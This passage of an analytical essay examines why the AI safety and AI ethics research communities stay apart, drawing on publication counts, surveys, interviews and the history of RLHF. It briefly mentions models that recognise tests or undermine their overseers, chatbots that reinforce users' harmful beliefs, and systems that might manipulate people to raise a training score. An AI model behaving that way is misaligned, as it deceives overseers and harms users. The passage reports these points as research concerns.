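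Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none name Black communities. Silva interprets this through the work of Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the well-off white man as if he stood for all of humanity. On this view, safety researchers call a harm a catastrophe if it would reach that man and bias if it falls on Black people.

The definitions account for part of the gap, as Silva acknowledges. The ethics class consists of research on harm to people and groups, so most of its papers will mention such harm. Studies of social bias in language models usually go into that class too, and a warning about a global catastrophe doesn't count as mentioning harm to people. There may also be good reasons for a paper not to name a victim, just as an engineer who studies metal fatigue in aircraft need not mention passengers.

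Silva's other evidence depends less on the definitions. Of 254 papers that deal with race in either field, only three describe racial harm as a matter of safety. Some of the others studied safety measures and found that methods for removing toxic language, and some training meant to align models, harm users from racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented this as an ethics problem and mostly published it outside the machine learning conferences where most safety papers appear. A team that read only safety research could therefore install a toxic-language filter, measure less toxic output and count the filter as a success without knowing about the harm.

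The same concern applies more directly to the company frameworks, because they govern what companies do. Most focus on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set no level of discrimination at which the company must act. Silva found two exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers large-scale unlawful discrimination and sends such cases to an ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

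The conference papers fit less well with the idea that safety researchers neglect discrimination because they are preoccupied with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers (1.3%) deal mainly with control, deception by models, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risks, while 72% deal mainly with interpretability, attacks on models to find weaknesses, or alignment training. Almost 94% of the papers rely on automated measurements, and about 1% study people. Work on catastrophic risk may appear in company reports and preprints, which Silva did not include. But the pattern suggests that researchers choose problems they can measure on a model, which fits Kuhn's view that scientists look for puzzles they can solve.

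Ethics researchers at these conferences do much the same. Automated measurements appear in 69% of their papers, and studies of people in about 11%. At NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest machine learning conferences, almost half of the ethics papers are about privacy, a subject with well-developed mathematical methods. The split between technical and social approaches therefore exists within ethics as well as between the two fields. Reviewers' expectations may explain part of it, but surveys and interviews are better suited than publication records to finding out why researchers choose their methods.

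### What each community objects to in the other

Roytburg and Miller identify two objections that keep the communities apart. The ethics side makes the distraction argument, which is that concern about unlikely but enormous disasters takes money, talent and attention away from harm that is already happening, much of it to marginalised groups. On this view, those groups must wait for justice until researchers have dealt with a danger that may never arrive.

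Safety researchers can reply that the future danger is worse. Silva quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that he considered digital intelligence replacing humans "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". This reply depends on how likely the danger is. It also doesn't show that more work on bias would leave people less prepared for the future danger.

Whether one field takes resources from the other is partly a factual question. According to Silva, safety research grew from 34 conference papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% of all accepted papers to 6.4%. Over the same period, ethics research grew from 318 papers to 1,213, and its share stayed between 5% and 7%. Ethics research kept growing even as safety overtook it, which counts against a simple version of the distraction argument. But ethics might have grown faster without the competition,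 and its share did fall at the machine learning and language conferences, to 4.2% in 2025. These figures also do not cover funding or government attention, which the argument is mainly about.

The scoping argument, made from the safety side, is that ethics researchers often recommend justice or inclusion without specifying what an engineer should change in a model or its training. In terms of the four parts of a framing, they describe a harm and a cause but offer no remedy that the technical team can carry out and no measure of progress.

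This is a fair objection to some proposals, and a team that rejects a recommendation because it can't tell how to meet it is not resisting a new framing. But the objection assumes that the technical team has to do the work, when somebody else in the company could let users appeal against an automated decision or stop selling the system to a particular customer. The objection is also weaker where a measure already exists. Roytburg and Miller propose tests that a model would pass only if it both withstood attempts to bypass its safeguards and treated different groups fairly. NVIDIA's rule shows that a company can cover discrimination in a safety framework, though we can't tell from the rule alone whether it has ever changed a decision.

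The distraction argument contrasts present harm with future harm, and the scoping argument contrasts specific advice with vague advice. Neither is strictly about whether safety is a technical or a social problem. A researcher could worry about human extinction and still think the solution lies in law and government.

### Casper's case for treating safety as an institutional task

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, holds roughly that view. In March 2025 he argued that the community should start treating safety as a never-ending task for institutions instead of a technical problem that somebody might one day solve.

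Casper begins by supposing that AI transforms the world and humanity survives. Either one group controls the technology or it spreads, and he thinks it will spread, as transformative technologies have in the past. Some of the people who acquire it will be malicious or reckless. Alignment makes a system do what its operator intends, so it does not protect against an operator who intends harm, and may make that operator more effective. It also does not prevent harm that arises from interactions among many systems and people. Alignment would therefore be enough for safety only if everyone in control of powerful AI were responsible and no catastrophe arose from such interactions.

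Casper compares this with nuclear technology, which almost always does what its users want. Nuclear war remains possible because of how states behave, and better engineering wouldn't remove the danger. He would therefore prioritize strengthening governments' ability to oversee AI, making companies more transparent and accountable, and preparing for disasters.

He offers two explanations for why the community has concentrated on alignment instead. Most of its members have technical training and are used to solving well-defined technical problems. A technical framing also suits AI companies, because it implies that they should build very powerful systems and align them, which could make them extremely rich.

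An alignment researcher replied under Casper's post that people in the field talk about governance and competition between companies all the time. Casper answered that he was judging people by their actions, and that large parts of the community, including most people who work on interpretability and deception, act as if a technical solution would be enough. As examples of actions, the researcher said that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had given up technical alignment work for governance, and that some funders and career advisers supported both. The researcher added that Casper's argument would be circular if he counted only people with technical jobs as the community, because they naturally do technical work.

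The critic also argued that technical and institutional work don't compete. Better safety equipment is worth inventing even though some laboratories study dangerous viruses without adequate precautions. One group can develop the equipment while another persuades laboratories to use it and a third argues that they shouldn't do such research at all.

Much of the disagreement comes from different expectations about AI. Casper thought it more likely than not that alignment methods were already good enough, so he saw little value in improving them. His critic expected future systems to be much harder to align. Another reader thought that systems far more capable than people would transform institutions within decades and make most of their current problems obsolete. That view implies a critical period in which much of the work is technical. Casper considered this unlikely and warned that people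 could use the idea to justify harmful actions.

These are substantive reasons for preferring a technical framing, and Casper's explanations don't refute them. By the test for resistance set out at the start, if training keeps the framing in place, opinion should divide by training. Casper is an exception, since he has a doctorate in computer science from MIT and, according to Shapira, who interviewed him for a podcast, is becoming a professor of public policy at Harvard. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute is another. These two cases show that people with technical training can change their framing, but not whether most do.

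Publication records can't settle the matter either. Silva classified only 21 of the 2,182 safety papers as mainly about policy and governance, which seems to support Casper. But machine learning conferences are an unlikely place to publish policy research, and Silva's ethics category contains another 183 papers on governance and law. Spending and hiring would be better evidence, because they show what organisations do rather than what their members discuss. Nobody in the exchange under Casper's post had such figures, and his critic could only guess that one large career adviser directs about as many people to governance and outreach as to technical work.

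### How far the wider framing has spread

In May 2026, researchers and officials met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their list gives some support to the wider framing. The previous year's list covered assessing risks, developing safe models and controlling them after release. The new list adds a fourth area, the resilience of society, because growing numbers of incidents had shown that preventing harm at the source was not enough.

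The list also has a section on system safety, an approach engineers developed for aircraft and nuclear reactors. It treats a company's procedures and incentives as part of the system. If staff discover that a model behaves dangerously, for example, the risk depends partly on whether managers act on the warning or play it down to protect other priorities. The contributors attribute most safety failures to weak risk management as well as flawed design, and note that few AI companies undergo organisational safety audits.

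On mental health, they recommend measuring whether models reinforce users' harmful beliefs, which a team can do by scoring replies. But they also call for trials that measure real effects on users, with a cautious, gradual release as in tests of new medicines. The second proposal is close to the relationship framing of the chatbot case.

The list supports only limited conclusions. Casper was one of its three lead writers, so it is not independent evidence that his view has spread, although the other contributors had several chances to comment. It also excludes policy research, so its section on society consists largely of technical projects, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing software faster. The list does not present alignment as close to solved, and it describes models that recognise tests or undermine their overseers as a major problem for safety testing. Agreeing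 that a subject deserves research does not commit anyone to funding it, and the contributors themselves say that current research greatly neglects AI's effects on society.

*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined 3,555 papers up to July 2025, about half from the two main ethics conferences and half from safety research, including preprints by 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, or how seriously the paper discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, or how far it combines the concerns of both fields. Counting scores of 3 and 4 as high and the rest as low gives four forms of engagement.

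| Form | Engagement | Integration | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement: leaves the other field's positions alone | Low | Low | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence: sets both fields' concerns side by side | Low | High | 72 |
| Critical bridging: works on a shared problem and states the disagreements | High | High | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: rejects the other field's framing | High | Low | 32 |

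Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found disengagement in 95.4% of the papers they could classify. They describe it as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but their scores can't distinguish a researcher who avoids the subject from one whose paper on a narrow technical question has no reason to mention it. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers themselves and at first agreed only moderately with the language model. Agreement improved after they read the model's reasons and revised their own scores where they found those reasons convincing, so the final agreement figure is not an independent check.

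How often papers mention the other field is more informative than who co-authored them. Three-quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mention the other field. Of the ethics papers that do, 5.5% reject safety's framing, while only 0.9% of the safety papers that mention ethics reject its framing. This may be because safety researchers find less to object to in ethics, or because their field is growing so fast that it can ignore its critics, and the counts fit both explanations.

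The few papers that engage with the other field have brought the wider framing into debates about values and evidence, but into hardly any of the engineering. About a quarter of the bridging papers and more than a third of the confrontational ones deal with how models learn what people want, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. Safety researchers have methods for training a model on human preferences, such as RLHF, and ethics researchers ask whose preferences those are. Both communities also question what safety tests prove, and outside the disengaged group, about three-quarters of the papers from each field discuss the evidence behind claims that a system is safe. None of the 59 bridging papers deals with making models robust to attack, a topic that a fifth of the disengaged papers address.

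Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the fields should stay separate because separate communities can follow different lines of research without diluting them. Their case for working together is strongest where one field's safeguard interferes with the other's, as with the filters that reduce toxic language but disadvantage minority users. They also cite a mathematical proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. A company that needs both will have to decide how much of each to give up, and it will get little help from researchers who study only one of them.

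## Surveys, interviews and fieldwork: what people in AI safety say holds framings in place

Publication records show what researchers worked on, but not why. Since 2023, several groups have asked people who work on AI safety about their reasons. The answers point to five things that keep framings in place: skills, measures, incentives, status and social ties. More than one study supports each of these, but only one compares the views of people with different training, and the accounts of social ties come partly from the same people.

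In surveys and interviews, people can report that they ran out of money more reliably than they can judge how much habit has shaped their views, and they notice bias in others more easily than in themselves. Argyris's consultants, for example, blamed their client and their managers. A social scientist who says that engineers dismiss interviews out of ignorance may be right, or may be rejecting a fair objection.

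### Skills: who thinks that studies of people count

To find out whether heavy users of its chatbot are losing their friends, a company has to study those users. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked why safety researchers so rarely do such work. They surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17 of them about "human research", which means collecting data directly from people through interviews, surveys, experiments or fieldwork. Among those surveyed, 32 did technical work such as alignment or interpretability, 26 did sociotechnical work (which includes psychology and social science), 25 worked on governance and 10 on philosophy.

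The survey described four risks and asked how useful various methods would be against each, on a five-point scale. Some methods involved people, such as tracking employees' programming skills over several years. Others, such as automated benchmarks, did not. Bo and colleagues then estimated how much more useful respondents found the methods that involved people. Adding up their published estimates gives these predictions:

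| Risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Biased decisions in courts and hiring (high risk, current) | +0.74 | +0.42 |
| Human extinction (high risk, future) | +0.41 | +0.09 |
| Programmers losing their skills (lower risk, current) | +0.36 | +0.04 |
| Smaller languages dying out (lower risk, future) | +0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers valued studies of people less, by about a third of a point, but still preferred them for biased decisions and were close to neutral on extinction and programming skills. The ratings also depend on the examples in the survey. For extinction, the options that involved people were working with expert testers and interviewing teams that had deployed powerful systems. A researcher could value studies of people in general and still doubt that such interviews would expose a model that hides its goals.

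Respondents also rated how severely 12 barriers had limited their own human research, from 0 (no impact) to 4. Lack of time had the highest average rating (2.6), followed by lack of funding (2.3) and lack of participants (1.8). These practical barriers affected all groups about equally, but other barriers affected some groups more than others.

| Barrier | Technical | Sociotechnical |
|---|---|---|
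| Not knowing how to carry out such studies | 1.9 | 0.87 |
| Preferring to use existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 |
| Difficulty complying with ethics rules | 1.6 | 0.67 |
| Doubting that such studies are robust or useful | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Technical and sociotechnical researchers reported the same amount of doubt about the value of human research, but they differed in whether they knew how to do it. If technical researchers avoided human research because of the arguments against it, they should have reported more doubt. The difference in know-how is what we should expect if a lack of skills holds people back. This is the most direct evidence that skills matter, but the question was only for people to whom it applied, so researchers who had never considered human research may have skipped it, and they may be the ones who doubt it most.

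Some of the doubts are reasonable. A policy manager at a non-profit told Bo and colleagues that existing trials of how people use AI were badly designed and poorly controlled. An industry researcher pointed out that companies update their models too often for anyone to evaluate each version with human participants.

The sample probably leaves out the strongest sceptics. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from an interdisciplinary conference, and researchers who agreed to an interview were likely to favour human research already. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research themselves, argue that the real divide is therefore wider than the one they measured, which is plausible but untested. A bigger limitation is that only seven of the 93 respondents worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about the companies that decide how to test and release models.

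In *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with 17 safety experts, Holly Elmore made the argument about skills more bluntly. She accused the field of convincing itself that the best way to save the world was the work it already enjoyed. She was describing other people's motives, so her remark adds little to the survey.

### Measures: a harm that nobody can count

Red teaming means testing a model by trying to make it fail. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did this work or were closely involved in it. One belonged to a team of four that checked the comments an AI system wrote on a social media platform. Each member monitored a separate list of keywords, and the team discussed the keywords but no broader goal. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and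 wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them.

Such a test can't detect harm in a reply that contains no keyword. The chatbot that told a man he knew his own body best would pass, because no word in its reply was harmful on its own. Few of the testers used research on users to decide what to look for. When Ren and colleagues asked the testers whom they were protecting, the answers were vague, such as teenagers or the platform's customers.

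Developers who build products on other companies' models also tend to define safety by what they can test. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) asked 16 of these developers an open question about AI safety. The developers talked about made-up facts, leaks of private data, offensive output and security holes in their own products. Gao and colleagues concluded that developers treat the abstract idea of safety as a matter of local engineering failures. However, the interviewers contributed to this result by steering the conversation back to concrete technical failures when a developer brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence. The interviews therefore show what came to mind first, but not that developers had no wider concerns.

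The developers' practices are more informative. Fourteen of the 16 described testing their models for failures, but only three described working out who would use the software and what might be sensitive for those people. Gao and colleagues then surveyed 86 other developers and compared their priorities with 874 reported AI incidents. These developers rated problems in the data they use to adapt a model most important (4.56 out of 5) and irresponsible or unintended use, which includes overreliance on the software, least important (4.21). Those data problems appeared in 7.6% of the incidents, and irresponsible or unintended use appeared in 30.9%.

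The mismatch suggests that developers give slightly more weight to what they control, but it is easy to overstate because they rated everything as important and the incident database depends on public reports. A news story can describe a company that let software dismiss its staff, but faulty training data is usually hidden from the public.

Measures also affect which work earns respect. *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor* (2024), which draws on 75 interviews with researchers, developers, artists and activists, reports that ethics work gained some legitimacy when people automated or quantified it, while work based on lived experience did not. An industry researcher complained to Bo and colleagues that coworkers invent a scale from 0 to 100 and then treat it as the definition of goodness.

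The evidence about measures therefore comes from four studies of quite different groups, which makes it the broadest of the five. Counting is not necessarily a mistake, because a team needs some measure to know whether a repair worked, and a keyword list is easy to apply and consistent. The team would be resisting only if it knew that its measure missed a harm and declined to look for that harm for the sake of the measure.

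### Incentives: launches, regulators and research budgets

Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then, a finding that calls the design into question is hard to act on. One tester's team broke into an AI system for predicting the weather and paused the sensors that supplied its data. The engineers defending the system had no way to repair the flaw. Managers had earlier liked the team's invented disaster reports and thought of using them for publicity, but they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. Another tester said that by the fifth day of an exercise his boss was hinting that the defenders should win.

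Ren and colleagues call this organisational resistance, meaning any conduct that preserves the status quo under pressure to change. The weather case also comes close to resistance in the narrower sense defined earlier, but the managers rejected a finding, not a framing, since presumably everyone agreed that strangers should not be able to switch off the sensors. The account comes only from the tester, and the managers may have had reasons that he did not know or mention.

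Regulation can also hold a framing in place. An engineer at an online retailer said that her company aimed to be the second least compliant in AI safety. It expected regulators to punish only the worst offenders, and it thought that stricter safety would make the product less pleasant to use. A company with this policy has no reason to look for harms the regulator has not named. By contrast, the makers of a psychological therapy system arranged for a counsellor to follow up when someone testing it showed signs of distress.

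These interviews are weak evidence about companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the participants had less than a year of red-teaming experience, some were university researchers, and Chinese rules on online content encourage keyword lists.

Academic researchers have a different incentive, which is to keep costs down. One researcher whom Bo and colleagues interviewed had planned a study of how people interact with AI, estimated to cost $300,000, but could not run it after losing a grant. Another put the cost of a computational paper at less than $1,000, and described a colleague who was running a large study of people but wanted to go back to benchmarks because a benchmark can be finished in a few months. These choices make sense for each researcher, but together they keep the field inexperienced at studying users, as in a competency trap, so its next study of users will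 also be slow and expensive.

### Publication review inside companies

A company can also influence research by deciding what its staff may publish. In *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by the news outlet Transformer, a former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering, and that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances rather than rigour. The employee said this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on", because a researcher who expects to be refused permission to publish has little reason to start.

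If that is right, the review can steer research without rejecting anything. Suppose a researcher at a chatbot company is choosing between a project to raise the share of acceptable replies and one to measure whether heavy users lose their friends. The second could produce a headline the company would hate, so the researcher picks the first. Nobody has blocked the second project, and the company's records show no dispute.

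The evidence for this effect is thin. The former employee spoke anonymously for fear of professional retaliation, and people who have left a company may be more critical of it than those who stayed. A former OpenAI researcher, possibly the same person, told Transformer that claims about AI's benefits were held to a much lower standard than claims about its drawbacks. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and spoke under his own name, said he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he expected that staying insulated would be harder now.

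Reports confirm that other companies have such controls, but for a different reason. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the story to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The new rules included a six-month embargo on some papers and required several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The stated concern was competition, so the rules may hold back useful engineering tricks more often than awkward findings about users.

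Outside researchers may face similar limits. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what external evaluators can publish. The companies were worried about trade secrets, which is a legitimate concern, but an evaluator who depends on a company for access could also start to avoid questions it would rather not see answered.

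A better test would compare what the same researchers chose to work on before and after a company tightened its rules, or before and after they left. If they took up awkward questions only once they were free to publish, the former employee's account would be much more convincing.

### Status: who can say that the problem is wrong

It is hard for a junior employee to tell senior colleagues that they have misdefined the problem. In one government project that Ren and colleagues heard about, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Another red team had four part-time interns. Testers in such positions can report bugs but have little chance of changing what the company counts as a bug.

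Students depend heavily on their supervisors. One told Bo and colleagues about a plan to slip neglected topics into a doctorate that would still look like ordinary AI research, because the supervisor cared only about benchmarks and building more general AI. A woman in a theoretical research group avoided doing studies of people because she expected colleagues to dismiss such work as "'woman' research".

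In the survey, however, respondents rated damage to their careers lowest of the 12 barriers, at 0.93 out of 4. They rated concern about acceptance by their usual journals and conferences almost as low. Status may therefore matter a great deal to a few people and little to most, or people may not like to admit that it affects them. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, so the evidence on status is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

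### Social ties and concentrated funding

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) gives the most detailed description of the AI safety community. Ahmed and colleagues studied four activities of the network that grew up around effective altruism and the prevention of human extinction: online forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that the community recruits members and produces knowledge through the same activities, so that each supports the other.

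Their introduction illustrates this with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group on superintelligence, finds the forums, takes up a career in reducing risks from AI and joins a company that builds language models. In the evenings the student reads safety papers posted by other forum members. At every stage the student learns skills and makes friends, but also absorbs a view of what the problem is. Recruits like this would do little to correct the official beliefs in March's simulation.

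According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. The paper proposes that researchers publish enough evidence for outsiders to check their claims. The ethnography explains how a framing spreads and survives, but not whether it deserves to, since a close community can still be right. Cancer researchers also have prizes, conferences and shared values, and that doesn't make cancer a poor choice of problem.

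Transformer also reports that most non-profit groups in the field rely on donors connected to effective altruism. The best known, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups preparing for transformative AI. Donors from the same circle pay for the main training programmes. In the San Francisco Bay Area, safety researchers, company staff and grant-makers are often friends, former colleagues or partners. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently chosen members for a new team, said that taking on somebody he already knew was much easier than vetting a stranger. If many people choose this way, someone with an unfamiliar framing will find it hard to get in.

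Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. This gives the outlet a reason to soften its criticism of concentrated funding, which if anything makes that criticism more credible. Its examples show that the ties exist, but not that a grant-maker turned down a good proposal because of its framing. Showing that would require the rejected applications.

Concentrated funding may not keep a framing in place for long. If a dozen organisations depend on one donor and the donor changes its mind, they all have a reason to change too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes the recent rush into mechanistic interpretability to Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. If he is right, money sped up a change of direction. The danger is that the field will commit to one framing at a time.

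Researchers who don't fit in may leave. *Abstracted Away* (2026) is a first-person account by three researchers who felt alienated from computational AI research and found a more welcoming group based at Stanford's education school. Leaving helped them, but it left their old community with fewer people who disagreed with it. Departures like theirs could contribute to the clustering in the co-authorship data of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, although three people are far too few to establish this.

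### More disagreement than outsiders expect

McLean found that people in AI safety held differing views in interviews between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven of the 17 experts accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, but two explicitly rejected it. Some worried more about extreme inequality or the gradual collapse of institutions. When McLean asked what mistakes the field had made, nine said it relied too much on theoretical arguments, eight said it was too insular, and four said its members deferred too much to a few leading figures. Three said it had neglected public opinion and policy.

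The numbers are minimums, because McLean did not raise every topic with every expert. McLean also chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which explains some of the extra disagreement. But everyone in the sample was at least partly convinced that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, although several experts criticised it.

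The sources that complain about insularity are less independent than they look. Adam Gleave and David Krueger appear in both McLean's interviews and Transformer's article, and FAR.AI, which Gleave founded, published McLean's study. A good part of the apparent agreement between these sources may therefore come from two well-connected critics.

In reply to the critics, Evan Hubinger defended the field's early theoretical work by pointing out that there were then no highly capable general-purpose models to run experiments on. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. His example shows why outsiders should be careful about calling a framing outdated. People who abandon a method when a better one becomes possible are not resisting change, even if their old papers look misguided today.

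Disagreement in interviews also doesn't mean that organisations will change what they do. In Bo and colleagues' survey, every group of researchers, including the technical ones, rated studies of people as more worthwhile than their current practice suggests. Expressing interest in a method on a questionnaire is easier than using it, so the gap probably exaggerates how many would do so. But if some of the interest is genuine, giving researchers the time, money and training to study users will achieve more than persuading them that users matter.

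## How training on human feedback became the standard approach to alignment

Before 2017, Paul Christiano began arguing that developers could train AI systems on people's judgements, a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most machine learning researchers he talked to thought this impractical because the judgements were expensive to collect. Within a decade, *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) described RLHF as a default ingredient in building many language models. Christiano had intended it as a first step towards something better. People who took part now disagree about whether RLHF became standard because it was the best method available or because it made products that sold.

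### Understand intelligence first, or align what developers can build

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, wanted to understand intelligence before anyone built a powerful version of it. Ngo (2026) reports in *What just happened?* that MIRI researcher Nate Soares said in 2015 that MIRI looked for problems people couldn't solve even if the task were far simpler. For example, nobody knew how to write a program that would reliably pursue a goal its designers had chosen, even with unlimited computing power.

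In November 2016 Christiano asked researchers to start from a different assumption, that developers would match human abilities with existing methods, without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He called AI built this way "prosaic". It would most likely be based on reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to raise a score. Developers could use a company's profit as the score, but nobody knew how to turn what people want into one. A powerful enough system trained to raise profit might manipulate people or governments to do so.

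Christiano put the chance of prosaic AI at more than 10%, and thought this was enough to make it the main focus of alignment research. Researchers could start at once, because they already knew roughly what such systems would look like. He also thought that AI was more likely to be prosaic if it arrived within 15 years, and that an hour of alignment work would then be worth perhaps ten times as much as if AI came later.

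Some researchers, especially at MIRI, believed that aligning such a system was probably infeasible. Christiano replied that it is very hard to show that a problem has no solution, because that means ruling out every possible method. If the problem was insoluble, researchers needed to find out early, since people would then have to agree not to build the systems.

MIRI and Christiano feared much the same harm, but MIRI wanted a theory to prevent it and Christiano wanted a training method. Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, thinks this division hid a third option, which he now favours, in which developers would build AI with known methods and researchers would align it using a deeper theory of intelligence.

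### From Atari games to ChatGPT

Human feedback could supply the missing score. In 2017 Christiano, by then at OpenAI, considered testing the idea with simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use real people. The first systems learned to control simple simulated robots and play Atari games. An early attempt with language models didn't look promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving then built a larger team, which completed its first language project in 2019. A second project made the method look ready for products.

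In January 2022 OpenAI made the resulting InstructGPT models the default for customers building on its technology. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) announced that this was the first time the company had applied its alignment research to its product. ChatGPT followed in November. By Ngo's account, much of its code came from WebGPT, a model that could browse the web. A researcher on the team at about that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, had argued that it was an alignment project, roughly because a model that could look things up would be more honest.

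Researchers took the approach with them when they changed jobs. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, had expected Sparrow's training to fail because it "seemed too easy". Amodei left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, which soon trained an assistant in a similar way.

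Christiano and Irving had planned to go beyond asking people to compare outputs, because people can compare two short summaries but may be unable to judge a long legal argument or a large computer program. In Christiano's proposal, iterated amplification, a person divides a hard question into easier ones, answers them with AI help, and trains a stronger system on the combined result. In Irving's proposal, debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, assuming that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Both proposals required a way to train models on expensive human judgements, so the team built that first.

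### What InstructGPT showed

For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired 40 contractors to write sample answers and to rank answers from OpenAI's models. The researchers used these answers and rankings to retrain GPT-3 at three sizes. Contractors preferred the answers of the smallest retrained model, which had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The largest retrained model beat the original in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when the researchers added examples to the original's instructions.

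The retrained models also invented facts about half as often (21% against 41%) in tasks where the answer should have come entirely from a supplied text. They gave about 25% fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but did not do significantly better on tests of social bias. The whole procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data that went into the original training.

The people who judged the results had helped to produce the training data, so the models might have learned their particular tastes. Ouyang and colleagues checked this with contractors who had produced none of the data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. But OpenAI had found them through the same agencies, so the check is weak evidence of what the wider public would prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that they had aligned the models with the stated preferences of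 a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, rather than with human values in general.

InstructGPT was strong evidence that human feedback could fix faults that raters could see, but it did not test whether feedback would work on a system with knowledge its raters lacked.

### How success could hold the approach in place

A company had good reasons to pay for training on human feedback even if it never thought about superintelligence. The training made GPT-3's existing abilities much easier to use, and OpenAI said it "unlocked" them. Researchers could measure improvements by asking people to compare answers, whereas MIRI's theorists had no similar way to show progress toward their goal. OpenAI also used its announcement of the work to recruit staff.

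Commercial considerations also affected the method itself. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests, a drop in performance known as an alignment tax. The researchers reduced it by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data into the new training. OpenAI explained that people are less likely to adopt an alignment technique if it makes models worse at tasks they care about. This is sensible, because a safety method only helps if people use it. But it also gives companies a reason to prefer safety methods that improve the product over ones that would prevent a rare disaster but irritate users every day.

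By 2022 OpenAI had engineers, contractors and software for human feedback, and a different method would have had to start without them, as in a competency trap. Christiano, however, counts this experience as a benefit, arguing that people who have put one alignment method into practice will be better at implementing the next, even if it is very different.

Turning down this kind of work could set a group back. In early 2023 the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague saw several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, but decided not to write these ideas up and continued with theory. Jan Kulveit, replying to Ngo's essay, said the group then had trouble keeping people and getting funding, though its funding has grown in 2026. He pointed out that researchers get almost no credit for steps they don't take.

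These incentives would have existed even if human feedback had been the best method available.

### The charge that safety work served capabilities

Ngo argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research (work that makes AI more powerful) has lost most of its meaning. In his account, people who said they wanted to make AI safe helped to build the first successful chatbots at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. They justified each step on safety grounds, saying that realistic experiments needed larger models, or that language models were a safer route to advanced AI than agents trained by trial and error. They also said that others would build the systems anyway, though those others were often safety researchers too.

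They also made an argument about "overhangs". If developers neglect a useful technique while computers keep improving, AI could advance suddenly when they finally adopt it, leaving society little time to react. Adopting the technique early might therefore be safer. Ngo objects that people used this argument to defend whatever kind of progress they wanted to speed up, and assumed that something else would slow AI down later. Some of his readers still defend a version of it. They say that if AI reaches a dangerous level sooner, it will do so with less hardware, which should make the last and riskiest stage slower.

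Ngo also says that colleagues avoided criticising AI companies in public. He could find no critical statement about OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, and he admits that he and most other alignment researchers at the company were no more critical in public. He once voted down a forum post by Adam Shimi, and thinks he did so because he was afraid the alignment community would alienate OpenAI.

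One of Ngo's readers, who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018, remembered similar caution there. The company advised researchers who were asked about extinction to dismiss the idea as science-fiction alarmism. Changing this took months of internal argument, and the early opposition came from the middle of the organisation rather than the top. When researchers keep their doubts private, colleagues can mistake their silence for agreement, which makes a framing seem to have more support than it has.

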